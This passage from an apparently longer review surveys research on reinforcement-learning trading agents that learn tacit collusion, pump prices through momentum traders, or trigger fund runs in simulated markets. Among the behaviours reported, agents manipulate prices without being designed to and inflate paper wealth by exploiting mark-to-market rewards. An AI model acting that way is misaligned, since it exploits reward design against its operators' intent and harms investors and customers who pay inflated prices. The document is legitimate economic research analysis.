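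These results hold only when noise is very low. A σ of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of a speculator's average order. Punishment remains the main mechanism up to a σ of about 2.7, which is under 3% of that order. In much noisier markets the programs also earn more than the competitive profit, but they stop responding to departures. The next section covers that result separately.

### Sellers who learn to wait

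In the liquidation game from the previous section, two agents each sell 100 units over ten periods, and neither has private information. The cartel benchmark is for both to sell 10 units every period, which costs each agent 13.00. Competing agents sell sooner, because each wants to sell before the other lowers the price. If they had to fix their sales in advance, competing agents would each sell about 22 units in the first period and a fifth less in each period after that, at a cost of about 14.14 per agent.

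In a study first circulated in 2024, Lillo and Macrì trained two agents with double deep Q-learning, a neural-network form of Q-learning designed to avoid overestimating the value of actions. The agents' costs fell below the competitive benchmark, and their schedules were often close to the cartel one. The result held at several levels of price volatility, even when the agents had trained at one level and traded at another. Lillo and Macrì describe the behaviour only as possibly compatible with tacit collusion. Low costs could have other causes, and they note that the literature is divided on how often punishment is the real cause.

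In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) varied what the agents could observe. Some agents had to choose all ten sales before the game began, so they could not respond to anything that happened during it. Some of their results could still look supra-competitive, so low costs do not prove punishment. Other agents could adjust their sales to the current situation, including the price. They stayed close to the competitive benchmark, even when the researchers redesigned the networks to give the price more weight. Agents beat the benchmark much more often and more persistently only when they also had a history of recent prices and their own sales, and they still fell short of the cartel schedule.

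This fits the punishment account, but memory may help in another way. If there is little noise, an agent can already work out how much its rival has sold in total from the current price and its own remaining units. A history adds the timing of those sales and may also make the pattern easier for a neural network to learn. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Lillo and Macrì's. The agents without a history were broadly similar in design to theirs but stayed near the competitive benchmark, which suggests the outcome is sensitive to details of the set-up.

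One such detail is the benchmark. The competitive schedule is faster when each agent's temporary price fall depends only on its own sale than when it depends on both agents' sales. A researcher who applied the faster benchmark to agents in the second case could mistake ordinary competition for restraint.

### One forced early sale

Koulouris and Campajola looked for punishment directly in their later paper, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*. All ten pairs of agents, which had price and sales histories, did better than the competitive benchmark but worse than the cartel benchmark.

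To find a profitable departure from the learned schedule, the researchers next trained a new agent against a rival that always followed the average learned schedule and could not react. In each of ten runs, the new agent found a cheaper way to sell. The learned schedule was therefore not stable by itself, so there must have been another reason the original agents kept to it.

Koulouris and Campajola then returned to the original pairs, switched off learning and forced one agent to open with the first sale from the cheaper schedule. That agent followed its own strategy again from period 2 onwards. The rival responded to the changed price by selling more than usual in periods 2 to 5 and less later. In every run, the forced agent lost more from this response than it had gained from the change, whichever member of the pair it was.

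The previous section's example, in which one agent opens by selling 20 units instead of 10, shows on a larger scale how this can happen. If the rival doesn't react, the departing agent's cost drops from 13.00 to 12.67. If the rival instead sells 14 units in each of periods 2 to 5 and 6.8 in each of the last five, the departing agent's cost rises to 13.31, because the price falls while it still has most of its units to sell. Reacting lowers the rival's own cost from 13.50 to 13.03.

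In this example, the rival helps itself by selling faster, so its response could be plain self-interest. Koulouris and Campajola tested this and found that reacting left the rival's average cost practically unchanged. They also sampled alternative schedules close to the usual one and found that the rival could have lowered its cost while doing less damage to the other agent. The response was therefore harsher than self-interest required, but imperfect training could also explain this. Such departures had become rare by the end of training, so the agents had few chances to refine their replies.

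The rival's response was also very small. The chart of changes in its sales runs from −0.08 to 0.08 units, and each agent has 100 units to sell. Selling an extra 0.08 units lowers the next price by 0.00008. This is detectable in the experiment because the random price shocks have a standard deviation of one billionth, but ordinary market noise would hide it.

Punishment outweighed the gain in all 10,000 test cases, but these amount to about 20 separate observations, one for each agent in the ten pairs. With fixed strategies and practically no noise, 500 repetitions of one test give nearly identical results. Koulouris and Campajola also check whether the rival moved enough of its sales to account for the required loss. That condition follows mathematically once the loss exceeds the gain, so passing it adds little evidence.

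In the training records, openings close to the tested departure became more common until about the 18,000th of the 40,000 training sales and then declined, as did cases in which the rival responded by selling more. This would be expected if the agents were learning that departures are unprofitable. But the training procedure was reducing random variation in trades at the same time, which could also have made such openings rarer.

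### Whether to call it collusion

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion", arguing that it means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, while Dou and colleagues say their programs have no agreement, communication or intent. This is a serious objection as a point about law, because Dou and colleagues note that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, and their simulations contain neither. It does not affect the economic finding, since the information-insensitive investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

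Economists usually define collusion by what the parties do. Lillo and Macrì quote a definition requiring strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a supra-competitive outcome and punish it for deviating. Dou and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that traders earn more than the competitive profit and that any of them could gain for a time by deviating at the others' expense. Traders who never respond to one another could meet this looser definition, so meeting it does not establish tacit collusion as defined in the first section.

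On the stricter definition, the low-noise result of Dou and colleagues is a good example of tacit collusion within their simulated market. The programs respond to departures, the response lowers profits, and the extra profit disappears when the programs can no longer observe the past price. The liquidation experiments show only that punishment could keep the agents to the slower schedule, because Koulouris and Campajola did not test whether the schedule would collapse without it. Their earlier work on memory partly addresses this question, although it used a different learning method. The liquidation game also replaces all other traders with a price formula, so it cannot show how much those traders would lose.

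Neither set of experiments shows that the mechanism operates in real markets. Two informed firms would have to account for nearly all the unpredictable trading in an asset before noise fell to the level at which Dou and colleagues found punishment. Lillo and Macrì's results at higher volatility do not settle whether punishment survives more noise, because costs can stay low without it. Koulouris and Campajola also tested only pairs of traders, and in the other market coordination weakened as more speculators joined. The mechanism would be more likely to arise in a thinly traded contract with two or three dominant firms than in the shares of a large company.

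The agents had also trained against each other. Dou and colleagues argue that long simulated training is realistic because hedge funds often train trading programs in artificial markets before using them. But a firm's artificial market uses the firm's guess about its rivals' programs, not the programs themselves. Two programs trained separately might react to different price thresholds, so one could ignore a departure that the other would punish, or start competing hard after a price that the other treats as normal. They could adjust to each other by learning in the live market, but they would have far fewer rounds there, and every experiment would cost money.

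Separate training may not be a complete safeguard either. Koulouris and Campajola's ten pairs of agents learned similar selling schedules without any contact between pairs, so agents with the same design might coordinate even if different firms had trained them. This is untested, because the researchers measured each agent's response only against the partner it had trained with.

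## Coordination without punishment, and what prevents it

When Dou and colleagues raised the standard deviation of noise trading, σ, from 0.1 to 100, their two speculators still earned about 54 each per period, roughly 10% above the competitive profit. But something other than the threat of punishment was now keeping their orders small. When the researchers again forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a single period, it earned more and the other earned less, and both placed their usual orders in the next period. An unexpected noise order, which had set off aggressive trading when σ was 0.1, also had no effect.

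### How bad luck changes a strategy

Dou and colleagues attribute the coordination to agents abandoning aggressive trading after unlucky results and then rarely trying it again. In the earlier case, the asset is worth 2 and the price is 1 plus the total order divided by 500. Suppose one speculator orders 145.8 units, halfway between the competitive and cartel orders. The other earns 60.8 on average if it does the same and 62.5 if it places the competitive order of 166.7. A noise order of 100 units moves the price by 0.2, which changes the profit on the competitive order by 33.3, far more than the average gain of 1.7 from placing it.

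Suppose the agent's estimates start out accurate, its learning rate is 0.1 and it ignores later profits. The table shows what one unlucky or lucky trade does:

| | Estimate for large order | Estimate for small order | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62.5 | 60.8 | Large |
| After a noise order of 100 in the same direction | 59.2 | 60.8 | Small |
| After a noise order of 100 in the opposite direction | 65.8 | 60.8 | Large |
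| Ten average results after the lucky trade | 63.7 | 60.8 | Large |

After the lucky trade, the agent keeps using the large order, so new results gradually correct its estimate. After the unlucky trade, it switches to the small order, and its estimate for the large order stays at 59.2 because Q-learning only updates the action the agent takes. Organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold stoves too.

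The small order can have bad luck too, and a bad enough run sends the agent back to the large one. But each time the agent abandons an order size, it leaves that size's entry low. Eventually the abandoned entries are so low that only an exceptional run of losses would make the agent switch again. The agent is likely to settle on a size whose results vary less, which favours small orders, because noise affects profit in proportion to order size. Dou and colleagues compare the result to risk aversion, although nobody programmed the agents to avoid risk.

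Their agents used a learning rate α of 0.01, so a single trade mattered much less than in the table. However, an estimate that keeps updating at a fixed rate never settles completely. It varies around the true average with a standard deviation of

(standard deviation of one result) × √(α / (2 − α))

For the large order this is 33.3 × 0.071, or about 2.4, which is more than the 1.7 that separates the two orders. With σ at 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.0024, which is too small for chance to obscure the difference. This helps explain why the bias appears in the noisy market but not in the quiet one.

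Each agent makes a mistake here, since it could earn 62.5 instead of 60.8. But because both make the same mistake, each earns more than the 55.6 it would get if both traded competitively. Dou and colleagues call this outcome an experience-based equilibrium, in which an agent's estimates are right for the actions it takes but may be wrong for those it has stopped taking. They prove that such an equilibrium can exist at any level of noise. The proof covers every strategy from the cartel's up to just short of the competitive one, so it gives little indication of which the agents will reach.

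The missing response rules out punishment but does not by itself show that bad luck is the cause. Two other findings support that explanation. At high noise levels, the profit index rose as noise increased, and the discount factor, which matters a great deal when agents deter one another, had hardly any effect. The index dips at intermediate noise levels. Goldstein describes these levels as not collusive, whereas the paper says profits stay above the competitive level throughout.

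The noise level also changed who lost money. With σ at 100, the information-insensitive investors lost about 88 per period and the noise traders about 20. With σ at 250, the noise traders lost about 125 and the information-insensitive investors gained about 16, because they were often trading in the same direction as the speculators. The bias also appeared at low noise when there were few information-insensitive investors. In that market, informed traders have to trade cautiously anyway, so noise accounts for most of the movement in prices.

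### Estimates that rise and fall together

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza describe another route to coordination in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2024). They found that simple learning programs repeatedly drift into actions that pay better than the competitive ones because the programs' estimates become statistically linked. They call this spontaneous coupling.

An example from Han (2021), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, can illustrate how it works. Two market makers each offer to sell one share, at either 0.41 or 0.8 above the midpoint. One customer arrives every round and takes the cheaper offer, or splits the order if the offers are equal. A market maker's profit is:

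| | Rival quotes 0.41 | Rival quotes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Quote 0.41 | 0.205 | 0.41 |
| Quote 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The narrow quote of 0.41 pays more whatever the rival does, so competition should lead both agents to choose it. Suppose both have a learning rate of 0.1, consider only immediate profit, and start with profit estimates of 0.35 for the narrow quote and 0.30 for the wide one. Both quote 0.41 and earn 0.205 each, so their estimates for the narrow quote fall. After five rounds, those estimates have reached 0.291, and both agents switch to the wide quote in the same round. They now earn 0.4 each, so their estimates for the wide quote rise and they keep choosing it.

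Neither agent remembers past prices or observes the other. They moved together because they had the same estimates and received the same results. If the second agent had initially valued the wide quote at 0.25, it would still have been quoting 0.41 in the sixth round. The first agent would have earned nothing from its wide quote, lowered that estimate to 0.27 and returned immediately to the narrower quote.

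The wide quotes may not last. An agent that tries 0.41 at random earns 0.41, while its rival earns nothing and lowers its own estimate for the wide quote. After enough such experiments, one agent switches permanently to the narrow quote, the other soon follows, and both estimates start to fall again. The rival switches because of new learning, although to an outside observer the switch would look like a punishment. If researchers turned off learning before forcing one agent to abandon the wide quote, they would see no response from the other.

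*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) examines a related effect among sellers who learn independently and ignore their rivals. If two shops happen to raise their prices together, each loses fewer customers than it would have by raising its price alone. A shop that ignores the other will conclude that customers don't mind high prices. Earlier analyses assumed that the correlation between sellers' prices would settle, while this paper derives convergence from the learning process.

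### Market makers with no memory

Han mainly studies market makers whose Q-table has no states, only one value for each pair of buying and selling quotes. Because these agents can't punish a rival, Han uses the term "cooperation" instead of "collusion". The set-up loosely resembles a dark pool, a private trading venue that shows participants very little about current orders.

In one of Han's games, the possible quotes are 0.1 and 0.8, and customers trade at any price. Two agents that both quote 0.8 earn 0.4 each, while one that undercuts to 0.1 earns 0.1. Neither has a reason to undercut, so the wide spread is a Nash equilibrium, and the agents usually learn it. Customers then pay eight times as much as they would at the narrow spread. The equilibrium depends on the large gap between the two prices, because an agent that could quote 0.79 would earn almost twice as much by undercutting.

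Han's more surprising result is that agents with many spreads to choose from can largely avoid the lowest, even when it is the only Nash equilibrium. These agents choose action c with a probability proportional to

e^(q(c)/λ)

where q(c) is the estimated value of the action and λ, called the temperature, controls randomness. If two actions have values of 0.4 and 0.3, an agent with λ at 0.1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and one with λ at 0.01 picks it practically always. Wide spreads dominated at moderate temperatures, and lower temperatures favoured the lowest spread.

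Each agent's randomness can give the other a reason to quote wider. Suppose a rival picks at random from eight quotes between 0.3 and 1.0. A market maker earns 0.28 on average by quoting 0.3, but 0.34 by quoting 0.5, because the rival's quote is often wider still. Undercutting every possible quote makes sense against a rival that is also quoting low, but it gives up profit against an erratic one.

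Rama Cont and Wei Xiong (2024) reached a similar result with neural networks in a more detailed model of a dealer market. Their market makers shared no information and still settled on spreads above the competitive level. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) cites this as evidence that independent learning agents need not reach an equilibrium. When they don't, at least one agent could do better by changing its quotes but hasn't learned how.

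### Two agents that profit from a rising price

The agents discussed so far competed for the same business. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a market maker and a "taker", such as a hedge fund, that trades against the maker's quotes. Both own cash and shares, and they trade only with each other. In each round, the maker decides how strongly a trade will move the price, and the taker decides how much to buy or sell. The price changes in proportion to the square root of the quantity traded, as studies of real markets have found.

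Each agent tries to increase its wealth, defined as its cash plus the market value of its shares. Suppose each holds 1,000 shares at a price of $10, and the taker buys 100 more from the maker, which pushes the price to $10.50. The taker pays $1,050 for shares now valued at $1,050, and its original shares gain $500. The maker also gains $500, of which $450 comes from the 900 shares it has left and $50 from selling the other 100 at $10.50 instead of $10. Their combined wealth has risen by $1,000, although the pair has no more cash or shares than before.

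Both agents therefore gain when purchases move the price a lot and sales move it little. Foscari and colleagues describe their strategies with five numbers. The taker buys with probability φ and otherwise sells, k_α and k_β set the size of its purchases and sales, and v_α and v_β set how strongly the maker lets each of them move the price. A purchase raises the price by the fraction v_αk_α, and a sale lowers it by the fraction v_βk_β. The price grows without limit, relative to a market where trades have no effect on prices, exactly when

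φ log(1 + v_αk_α) + (1 − φ) log(1 − v_βk_β) > 0

This is the average amount per round that trading adds to the logarithm of the price. If φ is 0.5, each purchase raises the price by 10% and each sale lowers it by 5%, the result is +0.022, enough to multiply the price about ninefold over 100 rounds. If each sale lowers the price by 10% instead, the result is −0.005 and the price drifts down, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves it 1% lower.

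Foscari and colleagues let each agent follow the gradient of its own expected wealth, adjusting its numbers in whichever direction raises that wealth fastest. They report that this always leads to strategies that meet the condition, even when trades are small and the market is very liquid. The agents need no threats or memory, because both earn in proportion to the expected price rise and so adjust towards the same end.

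Whether this counts as collusion depends on the benchmark, which here is a market where trades do not move prices. Real trades move prices even under strong competition, because market makers have to allow for customers who know more than they do, so price impact alone does not show that anyone has stopped competing. The gains are also only on paper, since each agent's wealth is valued at a price the two agents have moved, and neither could sell its holdings at that price because the only possible buyer is the other agent. The "social welfare" that collusive strategies maximise in Foscari and colleagues' theorem includes the same paper gains. In an open market, other shareholders would start selling as the price rose above what the company was worth.

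The model is more convincing as a warning about how agents are rewarded. Firms routinely value their holdings at market prices, and an agent whose reward follows that valuation can increase its reward by pushing up the price of what it already owns. A firm could weaken this incentive by rewarding the cash the agent brings in, or by valuing the agent's shares at a price the agent's own trades can't move much.

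### Whether better exploration removes the effect

In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated programs that buy and sell stored electricity. The programs seemed to collude, but Abada and Lambin argue that such results could come from poor exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Similarly, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, reports that Q-learning sellers show no collusion if they keep choosing prices at random often enough.

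The hot stove example illustrates this objection. The agent that had lowered its estimate of the large order to 59.2 would need only seven average results from that order to rank it first again. If the agent explored one time in twenty and chose among 15 order sizes, it would try each size about once in 300 periods, so the correction would take about 2,100 periods.

But Dou and colleagues' agents had already explored a lot, mostly in an early phase when the other agent was also choosing at random. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that programs cannot learn to collude in this phase, because a rival that sets prices at random does not punish anyone. For the same reason, an agent learns little in this phase about the rival it will eventually face. Dou and colleagues also say that the bias persists across a broad range of learning rates and exploration schedules.

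More randomness does not always help either, as Han's market makers show. An agent that experiments occasionally keeps its estimates up to date and stays fairly predictable to its rivals, but one that acts randomly all the time is so erratic that its rivals find wide spreads profitable.

A trading firm has reason to explore little, because every experiment is a real order that the firm expects to do worse. Even if poor exploration explained every case, customers would still pay the higher price, so the explanation matters more for what to call the behaviour and how to correct it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an argument by Jason Hartline that some of these outcomes are better described as unilateral non-competitive behaviour than as collusion. If an agent has wrongly rejected aggressive trading, its firm would profit from training it better,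 but better training would gain nothing for an agent that holds back because its rivals would punish it, unless the rivals change too.

Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity might prevent punishment but worsen the learning bias. Some learning rules avoid this bias by also updating the estimates of actions the agent did not take.

### More competitors, and different ones

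Álvaro Cartea and colleagues (2022) offer the most reassuring evidence from financial markets. They argue that a trader can't see what its competitors are doing and may learn nothing useful from prices, so they used bandit algorithms, which learn the value of each action regardless of state. According to Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, prices above the competitive level appeared in some settings but vanished with five or more competitors. These higher prices also took very long to emerge and seemed to require that all the agents use the same algorithm and start learning at the same time. Cartea and colleagues concluded that regulators need not worry. The need for a common start fits the coupling example above, where a difference in one starting estimate stopped the agents from switching together.

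Coordination also weakened in Dou and colleagues' noisy market as the number of speculators rose from two to nine. However, Han proves that even an infinite number of market makers does not guarantee the lowest spread, and Pastushkov's simulation frequently produces uncompetitive prices even with 100 traders.

In that simulation, a fixed number of shares is for sale each period. Every trader decides whether to pay for information about the shares' value and whether to commit 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 1% of its wealth. The price is the total money committed divided by the number of shares, capped at the most that traders are willing to pay. Together, the traders earn what the shares pay out minus what they spent on them, so they all gain if everybody commits little. But the seller has to sell every share at whatever price results, and the traders would gain much less from holding back if the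 seller could wait.

Whether traders coordinate therefore depends on more than the number of competitors. It also depends on how much business a trader wins by competing harder, whether customers can go elsewhere, and how exposed the trader is to better-informed customers. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied stateless Q-learning market makers and found that greater exposure to better-informed customers made their prices more competitive.

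Agents with different goals can also prevent coordination. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making: Competition Without Collusion* (2025) includes a market maker whose goal is to reduce its opponent's profit. This agent took business from profit-seeking rivals and narrowed the average spread, which shows that one aggressive agent can restore competition. But commercial firms normally train their agents to make money, and such agents have less reason to start a price war.

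Oberle and colleagues tested markets of two to four profit-seeking market makers, one of which had better information about the next price move. Where there was business worth competing for, the other market makers narrowed their spreads as the informed one narrowed its own. Elsewhere their spreads hardly changed, and they never widened. Learning agents can therefore respond to a rival's narrower spreads by competing. But the experiment was designed to measure how spreads react to a rival's information, so spreads could narrow in this way and still be too wide.

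Oberle and colleagues also checked how well their training worked. With only one strategic market maker, they could calculate the best possible strategy exactly, and the learning agent earned 94% to 96% of what that strategy would earn. They had started its practice rounds from randomly chosen holdings so that it encountered every situation. An agent trained this carefully is less likely to settle on a poor strategy because of a bad early experience, at least while it has no learning rivals.

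### Do the simulations carry over to real markets?

Goldstein worries less about external validity, or whether laboratory results carry over to real trading, with algorithms than with people, because a program can't distinguish the two settings. But the same program can learn something different in a different market, and the critics' objections are mostly about this.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes an experiment in which collusion broke down when researchers moved trained agents from their training environment to the market. The review also reports little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices, although most of the research relies on it. Dou and colleagues reply that Q-learning underlies many more advanced methods and that the bias arises because agents return to what has worked, which is a general feature of reinforcement learning. That explanation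 is plausible for the hot stove effect but less so for Han's wide spreads, which depend on a particular rule for choosing actions at random.

Training time is a stronger objection to some mechanisms than to others. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* calculates it for Calvano and colleagues' simulated shops, whose Q-table has 3,375 entries. Visiting each entry 20 times takes 67,500 periods, or 185 years for a shop that changes its price daily, and the programs still have to learn to collude after that. A market maker that updates its quotes every second would need less than three trading days for the same number of periods, and Han argues that collusion is more realistic in securities markets for this reason. The paper also cites studies of retail petrol, where margins rose gradually and coordination took a couple of years to develop, about as long as it takes among people.

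The hot stove effect can arise after only a few unlucky trades, and an agent with less experience is more likely to misjudge its options. The tilt towards small orders takes longer, because it builds up as the agent repeatedly abandons one size for another. An agent with little experience could just as well settle on orders that are too large, which would reduce its rivals' earnings.

Real markets also change, whereas existing simulations typically assume a fixed economic environment, according to *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025). Calvano and colleagues found that their programs still colluded when demand varied at random, but random variation around a stable pattern is easier to learn than a change in the pattern itself. An agent that has wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trading will try large orders again if small ones suddenly do badly, and may then correct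 its mistake. But if the market becomes more volatile, the agent will have more unlucky trades, which could reinforce the mistake.

The most serious obstacle to this coordination is probably a mixture of algorithms. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues say that coordination through learning bias works provided that the speculators use "equally naive algorithms". In the example with the asset worth 2, if one agent keeps ordering 145.8 units, a better-trained rival's best reply is to order 177, which earns the rival 62.7. The naive agent's profit falls from 60.8 to 51.6, less than it would earn under competition, and the price rises from 1.58 to 1.65, close to the competitive 1.67. One capable competitor is enough to remove most of the benefit of restraint, and the naive agent's poor results give its firm a reason to retrain it.

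Firms may differ less than this suggests. Aldridge points out that markets can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, but that agents trained on similar data or running the same underlying model may share their errors. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* cites Cao and Hu (2026), who found that a shared AI model can lead to prices above the competitive level. Using different algorithms does not fully protect against high prices either. Pastushkov cites a 2023 study by Rocher and colleagues in which programs with different learning rules still reached high prices, because one of them could model how the others learned and steer them there. This is the opponent shaping described earlier, which requires a much more capable agent than reaching high prices through bad luck.

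## Price swings and runs among agents that learn together

When agents trade less on what they know, the price stays too close to its old level. A different loop can carry the price well past the asset's value and then bring it down sharply. It depends on momentum traders, who trade in the direction of recent price moves. *A Model of Financial Market Control* (2022) describes how speculators exploit these traders. It uses a rule from a 1990 model by De Long and colleagues, in which momentum traders automatically buy today if the price rose yesterday. Speculators start a rise, wait for the momentum traders to extend it, and sell to them at the higher price.

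One speculator with enough money could do this alone. If several have to act together, each needs some assurance that the others won't sell first. Goldstein notes that economists have thought human traders could hardly coordinate in this way without communicating. Goldstein, Dou and Ji tested whether learning agents could.

### Reacting and planning

Dou (2026) summarises the study in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. The study simulates a market with momentum traders, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs who have limited means to trade against mispricing. The speculators use a more capable form of learning than those in the trio's earlier paper. Goldstein calls the earlier form "reactive Q-learning" because the program only adjusts to outcomes that have already happened. The new form, "AI planning" or "coupled Q-learning", adds some structure that helps the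 program anticipate and prepare for events.

Reactive Q-learning counts later profits but is slow to credit them to the action that made them possible. Suppose a speculator buys in period 1, waits for two periods, and sells in period 4 for a profit of $190, its only reward. All its estimates start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.1, and future profits count in full. The first attempt raises its estimate for selling to $19 and changes nothing else. The second raises its estimate for waiting in period 3 to $1.90. Its estimate for buying stays at zero until the fourth attempt, when it rises to about 2 cents.

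In the usual textbook form of planning, an agent also learns what tends to follow each action, such as how far a price keeps rising after a large purchase. Between real trades, it simulates sequences of actions and results and updates its estimates from those too. It can therefore link the purchase to the eventual sale after far fewer real attempts.

### One price path in stages

The two share traders from the first section show how the scheme works. A share trades at $10.00, two speculators know it is worth $10.12, and every hundred shares bought raises the price by 1 cent. When they competed, each bought 400 shares and earned $16. In this version, the market also has momentum traders, who buy 80 shares for every cent the price rose in the previous period, and the news becomes public in period 5.

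| Period | Trades | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each speculator buys 1,000 shares | $10.20 |
| 2 | Momentum traders buy 1,600 | $10.36 |
| 3 | Momentum traders buy 1,280 | $10.49 |
| 4 | The speculators sell all 2,000; momentum traders buy 1,024 | $10.39 |
| 5 | The news becomes public | $10.12 |

The speculators buy so much in period 1 that they pay 8 cents more than the share is worth. They still earn 19 cents a share, or about $190 each, because the momentum traders push the price higher and then buy as the speculators sell. The momentum traders lose about $1,130 in total. The speculators collect $381 of this, and the rest goes to others who sold at the inflated prices, such as market makers.

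Goldstein reports the same sequence in the simulation. The asset's true value rises, the speculators push the price above it, and they then reduce their holdings as the price falls back to that value. In his slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) calls the last stage a "crash-like reversal". The scheme also works in the other direction, with the speculators selling first to create what Dou calls a negative bubble. Neither reactive Q-learning nor ordinary competition produced this price path. Goldstein shows it in a chart but gives no figures for the added volatility or the speculators' profit, so his account is evidence for the pattern but not for its size.

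According to Dou, the agents settle on this behaviour when momentum trading is strong. In the example, weaker momentum trading would make it unprofitable. If the momentum traders bought only 50 shares for every cent of the previous rise, the speculators would sell at $10.175 in period 4, less than they had paid, and each would lose $25.

### Two obstacles to coordination

Dou identifies two problems that make a coordinated bubble harder to sustain than the restraint described in earlier sections. The first is that a plan both speculators were willing to start may stop being worth following once the bubble is large. In the example, the plan is for each to hold its shares until period 4. If one sells 440 shares in period 3 instead, its profit rises from $190.40 to $194.27, while the other's drops to $155.20. Both have this incentive to sell early, and if both do, the bubble ends sooner.

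The second problem is that punishment is weak without a large bubble. If one speculator doesn't buy in period 1, the price is lower and attracts fewer momentum traders. The other speculator then has no large bubble to burst, so it can do little to hurt the first.

In the simulations, the agents overcame both problems without communicating. Dou attributes this to "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein says these resemble the earlier study's rules, under which an unusual price set off aggressive trading, but that the longer scheme is harder to sustain.

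A big reason for caution about applying the result is that the momentum traders in such a market follow a fixed rule and never learn from their losses. Real trend followers who repeatedly lost money this way would run short of capital or change their rule, and either would weaken the feedback that the speculators need. Arbitrageurs with more money would also sell as soon as the price passed $10.12. The mechanism is therefore most plausible where many investors chase trends and few can bet against them.

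### Manipulation by a single learner

An agent can discover manipulation without other learning agents in the market. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) trained a trader in an artificial market where its own orders moved the price, using a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the strategies that do best. The trader learned to manipulate the market, though its designer had not intended it to. The paper argues that a trader can find manipulation only if its training includes its own price impact, because a trader trained on replayed historical prices can't discover that buying pushes a price up.

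This protection weakens as firms build better simulators, because a simulator must include price impact to estimate trading costs well. An agent that learns while trading live doesn't have this protection. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) studies a single reinforcement-learning agent in a market where price impact is not proportional to order size. It compares the agent with a conventional strategy that knows the correct form of the market model but has to estimate its parameters from limited data. The paper concludes that learning algorithms can exploit this kind of price impact in practice and recommends designing reward functions carefully.

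A suspicious rise and fall in a price is thus weak evidence that several agents have learned to work together. One agent may have found the pattern alone, or a person may have programmed it.

### A run on a fund

Learning agents can also destabilise a market by leaving it together. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a mutual fund whose investors must decide whether to withdraw their money. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1, because assets sold in a hurry fetch a poor price. The experiment has no traded price.

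Fifty investors hold one share each. Twenty never leave, and the other 30 decide at the same moment whether to redeem their share for 1 or stay. If W of them redeem, each investor who stays receives

(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ

where θ measures the strength of the economy. Below a θ of 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do. Above about 0.77, staying is best whatever the others do. In between, the right choice depends on the other investors. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else leaves but only 0.79 if the other 29 all do, so both a calm market and a full run are equilibria.

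Anand and colleagues first replaced the 30 active investors with Q-learning agents and trained them for 500,000 rounds. The agents coordinated well, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. They acted as if each expected the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay.

The researchers then added default risk. Investors who stayed were now paid with probability θ and otherwise got nothing. This leaves the average payoff from staying unchanged, so risk-neutral investors should behave as before. But the Q-learning agents now redeemed in large numbers at values of θ where staying would have been better for them whatever the others did. They switched from full redemption to none at a θ of about 0.85.

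The cause is the hot stove effect, which here makes agents avoid staying after they have been caught in a default. For example, if θ = 0.8 and everybody stays, staying pays 2 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest, averaging 1.60. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, an agent with an accurate estimate would need five defaults in a row before its estimate fell below the 1 it can get by redeeming. That happens about once in 3,000 sequences of five rounds, but each value of θ comes up about 20,000 times in training.

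Every agent that leaves also makes staying less attractive to the rest. Once the other 29 have left, the average payoff from staying is only 1.05, and a single default pushes the last agent's estimate of it below 1. This is a feedback loop, because what one agent learns changes the payoffs the others learn from.

The experiment does not show how much of the run this loop causes. A lone Q-learning investor could also learn to fear defaults, and Anand and colleagues tested a lone investor only without default risk. A default also hits every agent who stayed, all at once, so the agents could leave together just from shared bad luck. A version with no defaults gives cleaner evidence. In it, each agent received a slightly inaccurate private reading of θ. Agents with pessimistic readings redeemed, which reduced the payoff to those who stayed and lowered their estimates too. Redemptions exceeded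 the theoretical prediction but remained partial, because differences in what the agents observed kept them from all moving together.

Unlike the speculators that learned to trade less, these investors harm themselves. Anand and colleagues call the outcome "lose-lose" in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary for the ECB. A supervisor who looked only for unusually high profits would therefore miss this kind of loop.

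### How fragile the fund result is

The size of the loss in a default strongly affects when agents redeem. When Anand and colleagues let investors recover 0.75 instead of nothing, and adjusted the payoff in good times to keep the average the same, the θ at which agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. Agents then no longer redeemed where staying was the best choice whatever the others did. In another version, all the investors were active and the fund could run out of money while paying those who left. This made excessive redemptions worse, and agents redeemed up to a θ of about 0.95.

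With θ at 0.8, the agents at first learned to stay, but some groups reversed much later. Groups with higher learning rates reversed earlier, and the slowest learners were still staying when the experiment ended. Anand and colleagues expect slow learning to delay the run rather than prevent it. If so, a group of agents could pass a long test and run afterwards.

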